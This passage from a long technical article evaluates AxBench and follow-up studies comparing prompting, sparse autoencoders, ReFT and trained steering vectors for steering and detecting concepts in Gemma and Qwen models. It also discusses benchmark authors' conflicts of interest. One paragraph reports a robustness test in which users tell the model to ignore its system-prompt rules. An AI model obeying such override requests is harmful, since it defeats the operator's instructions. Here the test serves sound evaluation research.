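|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations at four layers | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only) | all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | weights at four layers | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, with one vector | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | activations, with one vector | 0.239 |
| SAE | activations, with one vector | 0.165 |
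| SAE-A | activations, with one vector | 0.157 |
| LAT | activations, with one vector | 0.127 |
| PCA | activations, with one vector | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | activations, with one vector | 0.098 |

The supervised steering vector came last, below the linear probe. Wu and colleagues give the same ranking, with prompting first and fine-tuning second, in the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. Their leaderboard lists the same scores for prompting and the single-vector methods.

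Because no answer can score between 0 and 1, each method's average shows roughly how often it worked at all. If a share *p* of the answers score above zero, the average is between *p* and 2*p*. The SAE's average of 0.165 therefore means that between 8% and 17% of its answers got at least 1 on all three ratings. The share was between 45% and 89% for prompting, and between 5% and 10% for the linear probe. Most of the single-vector methods thus failed on most answers, and comparisons among them are between low success rates.

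The averages also combine quite different results for the two models.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

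On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT were practically tied, and LoReFT was ahead by 0.003 on one of the two lists. Prompting's clear lead comes entirely from the larger model. A paper that tested only Gemma-2-2B could not have concluded that prompting beats every other method. The smaller model is also the right place to judge full fine-tuning, whose 0.676 compares with about 0.71 for both prompting and LoReFT there. (Prompting doesn't act at any particular layer. Its two scores for each model differ because the lists of concepts differ, and because the outputs are partly random.)

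The SAE's average score barely changed with model size, from 0.164 on Gemma-2-2B to 0.166 on Gemma-2-9B. Prompting's average rose by half, as one would expect if the larger model is better at following instructions. The gap between the two methods therefore depends on how capable the model is, and results from two small models are a poor guide to how large it would be on others.

The evidence that DiffMean steers better than SAEs comes mostly from the earlier layer of each model, where DiffMean led by 0.120 and 0.131. At the later layer, it led by only 0.027 and 0.018. Each score in the table is an average over 2,500 answers (five for each of 500 concepts). Even if these answers were independent, a lead of 0.018 would be less than two standard errors.

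### Which simple methods beat the SAE

The paper's subtitle is "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". For steering, this is true of prompting and, by a smaller margin, of DiffMean. Linear probes, PCA, LAT and the supervised steering vector all scored below the SAE, even though the SAE had no training examples of the concept. These four methods and DiffMean are the five established techniques that find a single steering vector from examples.

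Some of these methods might have steered better with other settings. Wu and colleagues tuned the methods on the detection task, and settings that help a vector detect a concept may not help it change what the model writes. Linear probes finished within 0.002 of the top score in detection but scored low in steering, which could reflect a real limit of probes, poor settings for steering, or both.

The SAE's score is open to a similar doubt, and later researchers who selected features in other ways reported much higher steering scores. The original result is better evidence of how well a GemmaScope feature steers when someone picks it by its published label than of the best an SAE can do. Picking by label is still a realistic test, because a user with no labelled examples would have to do the same.

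### Detection results

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE | 0.695 |

The SAE detects concepts poorly when researchers choose the feature by its label. Out of 1,000 pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, it scores the wrong text higher in about 305, compared with 58 for DiffMean. Using the training examples to choose the feature instead reduces the errors to 83. The dictionaries therefore often contained a feature that detected the concept reasonably well, but the published label was attached to a different one.

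SAE-A steered slightly worse than the plain SAE, though, averaging 0.157 against 0.165. If wrong labels were the whole problem, and if features that detect a concept also tend to produce it, replacing the labelled feature with a good detector should have raised the steering score as well as the detection score. At least one of those assumptions must be wrong. If the second is wrong, searching for the best detector is the wrong way to find a feature for steering.

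Word counts reached 0.914 without using the language model's activations. They put 86 of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order, and DiffMean made only about a third fewer errors. This suggests that the words in the synthetic texts make the concepts easy to identify. If GPT-4o-mini is asked to work apple trees into an answer, it will probably use words such as "orchard", "blossom" and "harvest", and a classifier needs only a few of them. Many labels also describe vocabulary themselves, such as "terms related to apple trees".

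Hard negatives only partly remove this shortcut. An answer about the card game contains the word "bridge", but it also contains "trump" and "bidding" and is unlikely to mention San Francisco. A word-count classifier can use those surrounding words, even though the count of "bridge" alone doesn't distinguish the two senses.

An AUROC of 0.94 on these texts is weak evidence that the model represents more than vocabulary. This doesn't make the comparison between DiffMean and the SAE unfair, since both methods classified the same texts.

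High AUROC also doesn't guarantee a useful detector when a concept is rare. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the texts about apple trees and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half the texts are about apple trees, nine out of ten flags are correct. If there are 100 other texts for each one about apple trees, only about one in twelve flags is correct, although the AUROC is the same. Wu and colleagues included a version of the detection test with this 100-to-1 ratio in their released code because they expected fewer than 1% of texts to be positive in real use.

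### Labels, the judge and other limits

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the feature labels are weak, and say they plan to add tasks as labelling techniques improve. They also note that nobody has a true list of a model's features to check an SAE against. An SAE's low score therefore reflects both its dictionary and its labels. SAE-A separates the two for detection, but the original steering experiments don't show how much of the failure is due to each.

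Poor labels can also lower prompting's scores. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the published labels with tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", the prompts scored higher too. They suggest that the model may have understood the simpler labels better. Prompting can therefore score above 0.894, and AxBench partly measures whether a model can make sense of an awkward description.

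The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a further source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept rating of 0 to several outputs whose topic was close to the label or matched it fully. Under the harmonic mean, each of these mistakes makes the whole score 0. In a small trial with Danish bachelor students, they found signs that people rated some outputs more generously than the judge did, but no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another. The trial was too small to rule out such a bias. It is worth checking for because GPT-4o-mini also writes the steering prompts and the trained methods' training examples, so it may give higher ratings to answers that bring in a concept the way it would.

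The original experiments also used small models and short answers. In the follow-up, Wu and colleagues raised the answer limit from 128 tokens to 768 and tested Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547, respectively. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the follow-up also used a smaller list of 100 concepts and adjusted the data to measure steering better. They still show that prompting can score well above its original results. Wu and colleagues also concede that intervention methods may not perform at their best with AxBench's training data, and that larger, better datasets could help.

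In a summary for general readers, Wu and colleagues describe steering as getting a model to talk about a topic or avoid it. The original scores cover only the first of these. The follow-up also tested avoidance by reversing the concept rating, so that an answer scored well if it left the concept out. Prompting still scored higher than steering. On Gemma-3-27B, for example, it scored 1.258, while the better of two steering vectors scored 1.031.

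Prompting fell behind steering when the user tried to talk the model out of its instructions. The test used 20 rules of the kind a company might put in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and had the user tell the model to ignore the rule. On Gemma-3-27B, the prompt's score fell to 0.275, or 0.135 if the rule came after the user's message, while the steering vectors scored 0.700 and 0.734. Larger models resisted these requests less well than smaller ones, apparently because they were better at following all instructions, including the user's. AxBench's original instructions come from cooperative users, so its ranking doesn't carry over to this situation.

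AxBench's scores also leave out memory and computation, which supporters of steering vectors often cite in their favour. Zhengxuan Wu, a joint first author of AxBench, disputes the size of that advantage. In *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) calculates that a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory that a typical 7-billion-parameter model needs for a 4,096-token context, and adds well under 1% to the computation. A steering vector needs about 0.02% of that memory, but both amounts are small, and the prompt's share shrinks as conversations get longer.

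## How AxBench's rankings changed when methods were tuned differently

The supervised steering vector finished last on AxBench, below even the linear probe. A few months later, the same kind of vector beat ReFT-r1 in a 2025 follow-up by some of AxBench's creators. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li et al., 2026) lists both sets of scores. In the original experiments, the vector scored 0.072 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. In the follow-up, a vector with the same training objective scored 0.663 and 0.788 in those settings, where ReFT-r1 had scored 0.633 and 0.630. The main change was to the steering factor during training. The researchers had first fixed it at 1, but in the follow-up they drew it at random from ten values between 2 and 20.

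The original scores were accurate, but only for one training setting. A new paper that reused the 0.072 score would have had a weak baseline, even though the score came from a reputable source. Any method, simple or complex, can become a weak baseline this way because researchers usually put most of their effort into the method they are proposing.

Bao and colleagues ran into the same problem with Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model for which nobody had published AxBench scores. One of their baselines was RePS, the follow-up's steering vector, which is trained to make the model prefer answers with the concept over answers without it. RePS scored about 0.555 with training factors between 60 and 600, and 0.947 with factors between 20 and 200. They reported the higher score but cautioned that their tuning may not be optimal.

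### What may have held the SAEs back

Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by automatic label and detection accuracy, neither of which measures how strengthening a feature changes what the model writes. They also used SAEs whose features already had labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that these SAEs have more features active at once than the sparsest ones in GemmaScope. Google DeepMind trained most of GemmaScope on the base versions of the models, but AxBench tests steering on the instruction-tuned versions, whose activations may differ.

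The choice of SAE alone does not seem to explain the low scores. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 new SAEs for three models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. On an AxBench-style test without special feature selection, these SAEs averaged 0.133 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.171 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.142 on Gemma-2-9B, about as low as the original SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that sparser SAEs steered about as well as denser ones. The effect of using base-model SAEs is harder to judge, because none of the rebuttals changes only that factor.

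Steering with a single feature may also put SAEs at a disadvantage, since an SAE can split one concept across several features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, used labelled examples to combine a hundred or more features into one vector. When they steered the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's output, their best SAE variant succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a DiffMean vector and 47.6% for a probe. But on one task with Gemma-2-2B, the DiffMean vector did slightly better than all eight SAE variants. They did not compare any of these methods with prompting, and picking the best of eight SAE variants gives SAEs an advantage over a single baseline.

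### Keeping only the features that change the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong features. Some features mostly respond to what the model reads, while others mostly change what it writes. For example, one feature at layer 8 responds strongly to the word "primary". Strengthening it a little had no visible effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Strengthening a feature at layer 22 associated with "hair" made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

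To find features that change the output, Arad and colleagues use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a feature should promote most. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and strengthen the feature a great deal. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one the model now ranks highest and record its rank *r* and probability *p*. The feature's output score is the change this causes in a rank-weighted probability:

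$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Here |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A score near 1 means the model has become almost certain to produce one of the feature's tokens. The calculation needs no labelled examples and takes about six seconds per feature.

They applied this filter to the AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the average steering score for the features that remain at each threshold, along with scores they copied from the original benchmark.

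| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original score | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original score | 0.602 | 0.580 |
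| Prompting, original score | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it came before any filtering. At layer 31, rerunning the test raised the SAE's score from 0.140 to 0.387, three quarters of the total gain. Compared with their unfiltered rerun, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

The rerun used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. It also changed how the ratings were averaged. Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averaged over answers, while Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Both score zero under the original rule, but under the new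 rule the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.2 even though neither answer is usable. The new rule can never give a lower score than the original. Because of these differences, the SAE's apparent lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is not good evidence that it steers better.

The filter also changes the tasks, because it drops a concept from the average when the concept's feature has a low output score, rather than finding a better feature for it. The other methods are scored on all 500 concepts at each layer, and the SAE's score on that full list is still the unfiltered 0.293 or 0.387. In a separate test on features from every layer, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. If the strictest threshold removed 60% of the concepts at layer 20, for example, the removed concepts must have averaged about 0.12.

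The concepts that pass the output score filter may be easier for every method. The output score is higher for features that promote an obvious set of words, such as "hair" and "hairs", and a topic with an obvious vocabulary is also easy to prompt for. A fair comparison would have rescored ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting on the remaining concepts with the same judge. The output score is still useful for checking, with little compute, whether a feature is likely to work before a user relies on it.

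Wang and colleagues test the filter more cleanly, since they scored features the same way with and without it. It raised the average scores of their new SAEs to 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255, gains of 71–80%. Their own filter, which keeps the features that most change the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, reached 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. But they chose the final set for each SAE by scoring several subsets and keeping the best, so those last three averages include some selection on the results. Their abstract reports an average gain of 52.52% over the output-score filter, but the averages above imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. Averaging percentage gains over individual SAEs could explain the difference, because an SAE with a very low starting score can have a very large percentage gain.

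Later papers can copy scores like these without their context. Bao and colleagues, for example, list the SAE's layer 20 score as 0.546 in a table where most of the other methods had to steer toward all 500 concepts and GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts. They ran the posts through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the share of tokens in each post on which each SAE feature was active. They counted a feature as predicting a tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They compared these predictions with the real tags using an adjusted F1 score, which is high only if the predictions include most of the posts with the tag and few others. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag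 pairs.

They tuned this procedure by hand on layer 32, using seven forums: academia, biology, history, law, literature, physics and sports. They held out four other forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) and all of layer 17. Testing on these can reveal settings that work only for the topics or layer used in tuning. They report mostly similar effects across forums, with some variation.

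They also tuned the steering factor more thoroughly than Wu and colleagues had. For each pair, they generated answers to 20 instructions at each of 20 strengths. They repeatedly chose a strength using three quarters of the instructions and scored it on the rest. When they strengthened an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then advised drinking responsibly. This answer scored 1.5. When they strengthened a "China" feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it was irrelevant to the question.

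On several forums, the SAE steered about as well as the LoRA reference, while prompting stayed ahead. The comparison with prompting is fairer than the one with LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen rescored prompting on the new, simpler feature labels, which raised its score. The LoRA reference is the original AxBench score, which comes from other layers and the old labels. The simpler labels would probably have helped LoRA too, since its training examples depend on them.

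Easier labels do not fully explain the SAE's improvement. When the researchers tested 100 random features with their original labels as a control, their results largely agreed with AxBench's, so their version of the test was not simply more generous, as the rerun by Arad and colleagues may have been. On the new tags, most of the gap between the SAE and prompting in the concept rating closed, even though both methods had the same labels. The features the procedure selected also steered better than random features when both kept their original labels. Dropping the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so most of the benefit seems to have come from matching features to real tags.

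But the procedure also selects the tasks. It searches many pairs of features and tags and keeps the 50 that match best, so the test covers topics that the SAE happens to represent well. The scores don't show how well the SAE would steer toward other topics. Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with another public set of SAEs, so the success may be specific to Gemma and GemmaScope.

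### Trained vectors and prompting's lead

The stronger challenge to prompting came from trained steering vectors. An ordinary steering vector acts on every token of the prompt and the answer. Bao and colleagues add theirs to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. They learn the steering factor together with the direction, so users don't have to search for a factor for each concept. In the table, "preference training" means the objective that RePS uses, and an asterisk marks a score they copied from earlier papers.

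| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698* | 1.075* | 1.060 |
| Supervised vector, varied factors | 0.663* | 0.788* | 0.798 |
| Supervised vector, learned factor | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Four-token vector | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| RePS | 0.756* | 0.892* | 0.947 |
| RePS, learned factor | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Four-token vector, preference training | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

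The best vector beat prompting by 0.105 on Gemma-2-2B, where RePS had already overtaken it, and lost by 0.170 on Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen it won by 0.042, but only 100 concepts went into that comparison. The scores varied from concept to concept with standard deviations of 0.338 for the vector and 0.240 for prompting. If the two sets of scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

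$$\sqrt{\frac{0.338^2 + 0.240^2}{100}} \approx 0.041$$

The lead on Qwen is thus about one standard error, and a different list of concepts could easily reverse it.

The two prompting scores for Gemma were copied from the original 2025 paper. Bao and colleagues checked one of them by running their own prompts on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, close to the copied 1.075. They did not report a similar check for Gemma-2-2B, the model on which their vector wins most clearly.

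Tuning was again unequal, this time in favour of the vectors. For each version of the four-token vector on the Gemma models, the researchers list a grid of 192 combinations of training settings. They chose among these using three development concepts, which partly overlap with the test concepts. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote one prompt per concept, so the Gemma-2-2B result compares a carefully tuned vector with an unrevised prompt. A user might accept this imbalance, since one search serves every later concept on the same model and layer.

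The choice of instructions for tuning the steering factor can be enough to change a method's rank. To check the published RePS score on Gemma-2-9B, Bao and colleagues repeated AxBench's split between tuning and scoring instructions with ten different random draws. The scores ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, so the four-token vector's lead of 0.013 over RePS is too small to mean much. They also found that choosing the factor on the same instructions used for the final score raised RePS on Qwen from 0.947 to 1.138, which moved it from below prompting's 1.060 to above it.

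Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a steering method to imitate prompting. They ran the model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to see what the prompt had changed. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method therefore learns how hard to push at each token:

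$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The vector **z** sets the direction, and **w** and *b* determine the strength from the activation. A version called A-PSR does this at every layer. The training can leave out answers where the prompt failed, so the trained method may do better than the prompt it imitates. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their methods compare favourably with prompting on AxBench.

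### Longer inputs and general ability

AxBench's instructions average around 20 tokens in these experiments. Bao and colleagues also tested steering on longer prompts, of about 1,000 tokens, containing mathematics problems with worked examples. They measured the share of problems the steered model solved, its steering score on these inputs, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. The results are averages over 50 concepts, and both vectors in the table use preference training and a learned factor.

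| Measure | Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering score, long inputs | Prompting | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| | Four-token vector | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| | Vector on every token | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, % correct | No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| | Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| | Four-token vector | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| | Vector on every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
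| Multiple choice, % correct | No steering | 54.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| | Prompting | 53.7 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
| | Four-token vector | 51.3 | 56.2 | 59.2 |
| | Vector on every token | 37.8 | 41.3 | 39.2 |

Prompting performed best on every measure and every model, including the two models where the four-token vector had beaten it on AxBench. The vector that acts on every token left the models almost unable to solve mathematics problems, although its AxBench score on Qwen was close to prompting's. Part of this drop occurred because the researchers counted an answer as wrong when a model steered toward programming wrote a correct program instead of a number.

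These results also weaken the same paper's claim that prompting stops improving after Gemma-2-9B while steering vectors continue to benefit from larger models. Prompting's score stayed flat between Gemma-2-9B and Qwen on AxBench, but it rose from 1.33 to 1.47 on the longer inputs, where the models could write up to 512 tokens instead of 128.

Vectors still outperformed prompting when instructions told the model to avoid the concept, as they had in the earlier follow-up by Wu and colleagues. On Qwen, the every-token vector scored 0.925 in this test, the four-token vector 0.775 and prompting 0.125. Halving the every-token vector's steering factor restored the model's mathematics accuracy to 77.6% but lowered the vector's score in this test to 0.141.

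### Better prompts and a wider test

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models without relying on copied scores. DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer model than GPT-4o-mini, wrote both the training examples and the steering prompts. Each training pair has two answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, which removes the differences in genre and authorship that a method could exploit in AxBench's data. The comparison also included a simple prompt with fixed wording.

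The table gives some of their results for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Each number is the change from the unsteered model's score on the judge's scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Simple fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
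| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A new method can look better than prompting because it was compared with a weak prompt. The simple prompt brought in the concept less well than the generated one and reduced relevance almost three times as much. LoRA looks clearly better than the simple prompt, with a much higher concept rating for the same loss of relevance. It also has a higher concept rating than the generated prompt, but it loses more relevance.

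A-PSR beat the generated prompts on AxBench's overall score. Yang and colleagues then averaged 11 side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method, on either model, brought in the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. A-PSR still reached higher concept ratings than the prompts, so someone who needs a very strong effect may prefer it despite the side effects. The average also gives all 11 side effects equal weight, although their importance varies widely between users.

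Prompting also transferred best to other languages. When the researchers gave Gemma-2-2B instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, prompting kept all of its gain in overall score, while A-PSR kept 92% and RePS kept 57%. A method from *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which uses a single network of 97.6 million parameters to steer Gemma-2-2B toward any concept, lost the most. Its gain in concept rating fell from 1.06 in English to 0.47 in the other languages.

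This comparison used few of the changes that had helped SAEs in the rebuttals. Yang and colleagues selected features in the same two ways as Wu and colleagues, and used one steering factor for all concepts when they tested other languages. The SAEs are missing from the Gemma-2-2B results for that test, which leave out methods that improved the overall score by less than 0.1. The result is fair for SAEs in their original form, but it does not test the features that Jørgensen and Hansen would have chosen.

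The prompts were better than in 2025 but still largely untuned. Yang and colleagues tried several steering factors for each adjustable method and kept the one with the best average score on the test concepts, while the stronger prompting baseline used one generated prompt per concept. Writing five prompts for each concept and choosing among them on separate instructions would tune prompting in a similar way, without needing access to the model's activations.

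## Benchmark authors who also propose a method

The paper that introduced ReFT-r1 also introduced the benchmark that scored it. This arrangement is common, because a new method often does something that no existing test measures. It also gives one group unusual control over the comparison. Besides choosing the tasks and baselines, as in an ordinary method paper, the group chooses the score, the source of the data and how much effort goes into tuning each method.

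A benchmark can favour its authors' method without any misconduct. People who have spent a year on a method know which problems it solves, tend to think those problems important, and build tests around them. They also know how to run it well. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers may search for a bug when their own method gives a bad result, but accept a bad result from a competitor's method. Suppose that any first implementation has a 30% chance of containing an error that lowers its score by 5 points. If researchers fix all such errors in their own code and none in a rival's, two equally good methods will end up 1.5 points apart on average.

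Revising a benchmark can bias it toward the new method in the same way. Early versions of a benchmark have faults, such as ambiguous labels. If the new method does badly on one task, its inventors will look closely at that task, find a real fault and drop it, but they may never check an equally faulty task on which the method does well. They can justify every deletion, but the remaining tasks favor their method. Readers can't see these deletions in the published code, which contains only the final version of the benchmark.

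*The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) points out that referees and editors in computational biology require authors to compare their own algorithms with others, which forces them to be "judge, jury and executioner".

### ReFT-r1 on AxBench

ReFT-r1 is trained for both tasks that AxBench measures, detection and steering. It learns from texts written by GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the positive examples in the detection test. SAE training uses no labels and none of these texts.

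Labelled examples do give ReFT-r1 an advantage over SAEs, but DiffMean, linear probes and even word counts share it. This advantage can help explain why methods with labelled examples beat SAEs at detection, but not how ReFT-r1 ranks among those methods. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the SAE feature, the SAE's detection gap with DiffMean shrank by about 90%.

But the authors also have a stake in DiffMean. They present it and ReFT-r1 together as "supervised dictionary learning", a cheaper alternative to SAEs, and have released dictionaries of up to 16,000 concepts for each. The tie between the two methods at detection is therefore good evidence that the authors did not rig the test for their newest method, but weaker evidence that the test is fair to methods that don't use labels.

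The steering results are harder to reconcile with a charge of bias. Prompting, which none of the authors invented, came first. LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that seven of the eight authors had introduced in 2024, came second. Two other kinds of fine-tuning followed, and the authors' other method, ReFT-r1, came fifth.

They also reported a result that kept ReFT-r1 from ranking first at detection. ReFT-r1 had the highest AUROC on three of the four concept lists, but scored only 0.869 on the fourth, for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Its average over all four was 0.938, slightly behind DiffMean and the linear probe, though the differences between the three were not statistically significant. If the researchers had left out the fourth list, ReFT-r1 would have led DiffMean by about 0.011 on average.

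Nor did they settle for the first version of the SAE baseline that they tried. They tested four ways of steering with an SAE feature:

| How they steered with the SAE feature | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Adding its direction, scaled by Neuronpedia's maximum activation | 0.165 |
| Adding its direction, scaled by a maximum from AxBench's own data | 0.152 |
| Clamping it only when it is below the target | 0.090 |
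| Clamping it always, as Anthropic did | 0.088 |

The main results use the best of the four. Wu and colleagues also tuned each method separately, and they thank Neel Nanda, who knew the competing method well, for advice on choosing SAE features.

The supervised steering vector, which is trained for steering in much the same way as ReFT-r1, was the baseline most clearly weakened by poor tuning. The researchers had removed a limit on the vector's length that made it hard to use, but it overtook ReFT-r1 only after some of them retuned it. Part of ReFT-r1's original lead over other single-vector methods therefore came from a weak baseline. The group had already proposed a newer method, RePS, by the time it made this correction.

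The researchers also studied ReFT-r1 more than the competing methods. They measured how its scores changed with 6 to 144 training examples, and tested whether a linear transformation could map its vectors from one Gemma model to the other. Researchers normally give a method they propose this extra attention, and so come to know it better than the others.

AxBench's data and code are public, so outside researchers have rerun parts of it, changed the SAE features and disputed the ranking. The best outside check on ReFT-r1 is the comparison by Yang and colleagues, which found, as AxBench did, that ReFT-r1 steers Gemma-2-2B better than DiffMean but worse than prompting.

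### RAVEL: training for the score

A year earlier, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had also introduced a method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), alongside a benchmark, the test of factual edits that SAEBench later adopted. Four of the paper's five authors later co-authored AxBench.

To test whether a method has found a city's continent, for example, the researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the value of the supposed continent feature. They insert that value while the model processes "Paris is in the continent of". If the answer changes from Europe to Asia, the feature carries the continent. They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain French. The score gives equal weight to both requirements:

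$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}\big)$$

Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and Iso is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The test covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), an earlier method, learns a set of directions by training them to make such replacements succeed. Its objective corresponds only to Cause. MDAS adds a term for Iso, so its objective covers both halves of the benchmark's score. The table gives results for Llama2-7B, as percentages, on entities or prompt templates absent from training.

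| Method | Training signal for finding the feature | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | replacements that should change the answer | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask over neurons, multi-task | both kinds of replacement | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | replacements that should change the answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
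| MDAS | both kinds of replacement | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS came first on RAVEL and DAS second. Three of RAVEL's authors, Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts, had also helped invent DAS. Huang and colleagues report results for both versions, which show how much MDAS gained from training for the second half of the score. MDAS led the SAE by 11.5 points on new entities and 18.8 on new prompts, and this training accounted for 3.6 and 8.3 of those points.

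Training for the benchmark score is fair. Someone who wants to change a city's continent without changing its language should train for exactly that, and MDAS was tested on unseen cases. But its higher score than the SAE's mostly confirms that supervision helps, which Huang and colleagues themselves call unsurprising.

The SAE in RAVEL was also a weak baseline by later standards. For each type of entity, the researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, using the activations at a single position. That is about six activation vectors per feature if each sentence supplied one. Korznikov and colleagues later used 500 million tokens for each of their SAEs. RAVEL's SAE scored no better than roughly 50%, the score expected from an edit with no effect. Because it was trained on so little data, its score is weak evidence of what a well-trained SAE could do.

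Outside researchers have endorsed RAVEL as a test more clearly than its ranking of methods. Karvonen and colleagues included it in SAEBench, and Chanin audited SAEBench and found RAVEL among its more reliable metrics. Both used RAVEL to compare SAEs with one another, which does not confirm MDAS's first place.

### CausalGym: a control that removed the lead

A benchmark's authors can have a stake in the result without proposing a new method. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven existing ways of finding a direction, and the one that ranked first was DAS, which Potts had helped to invent.

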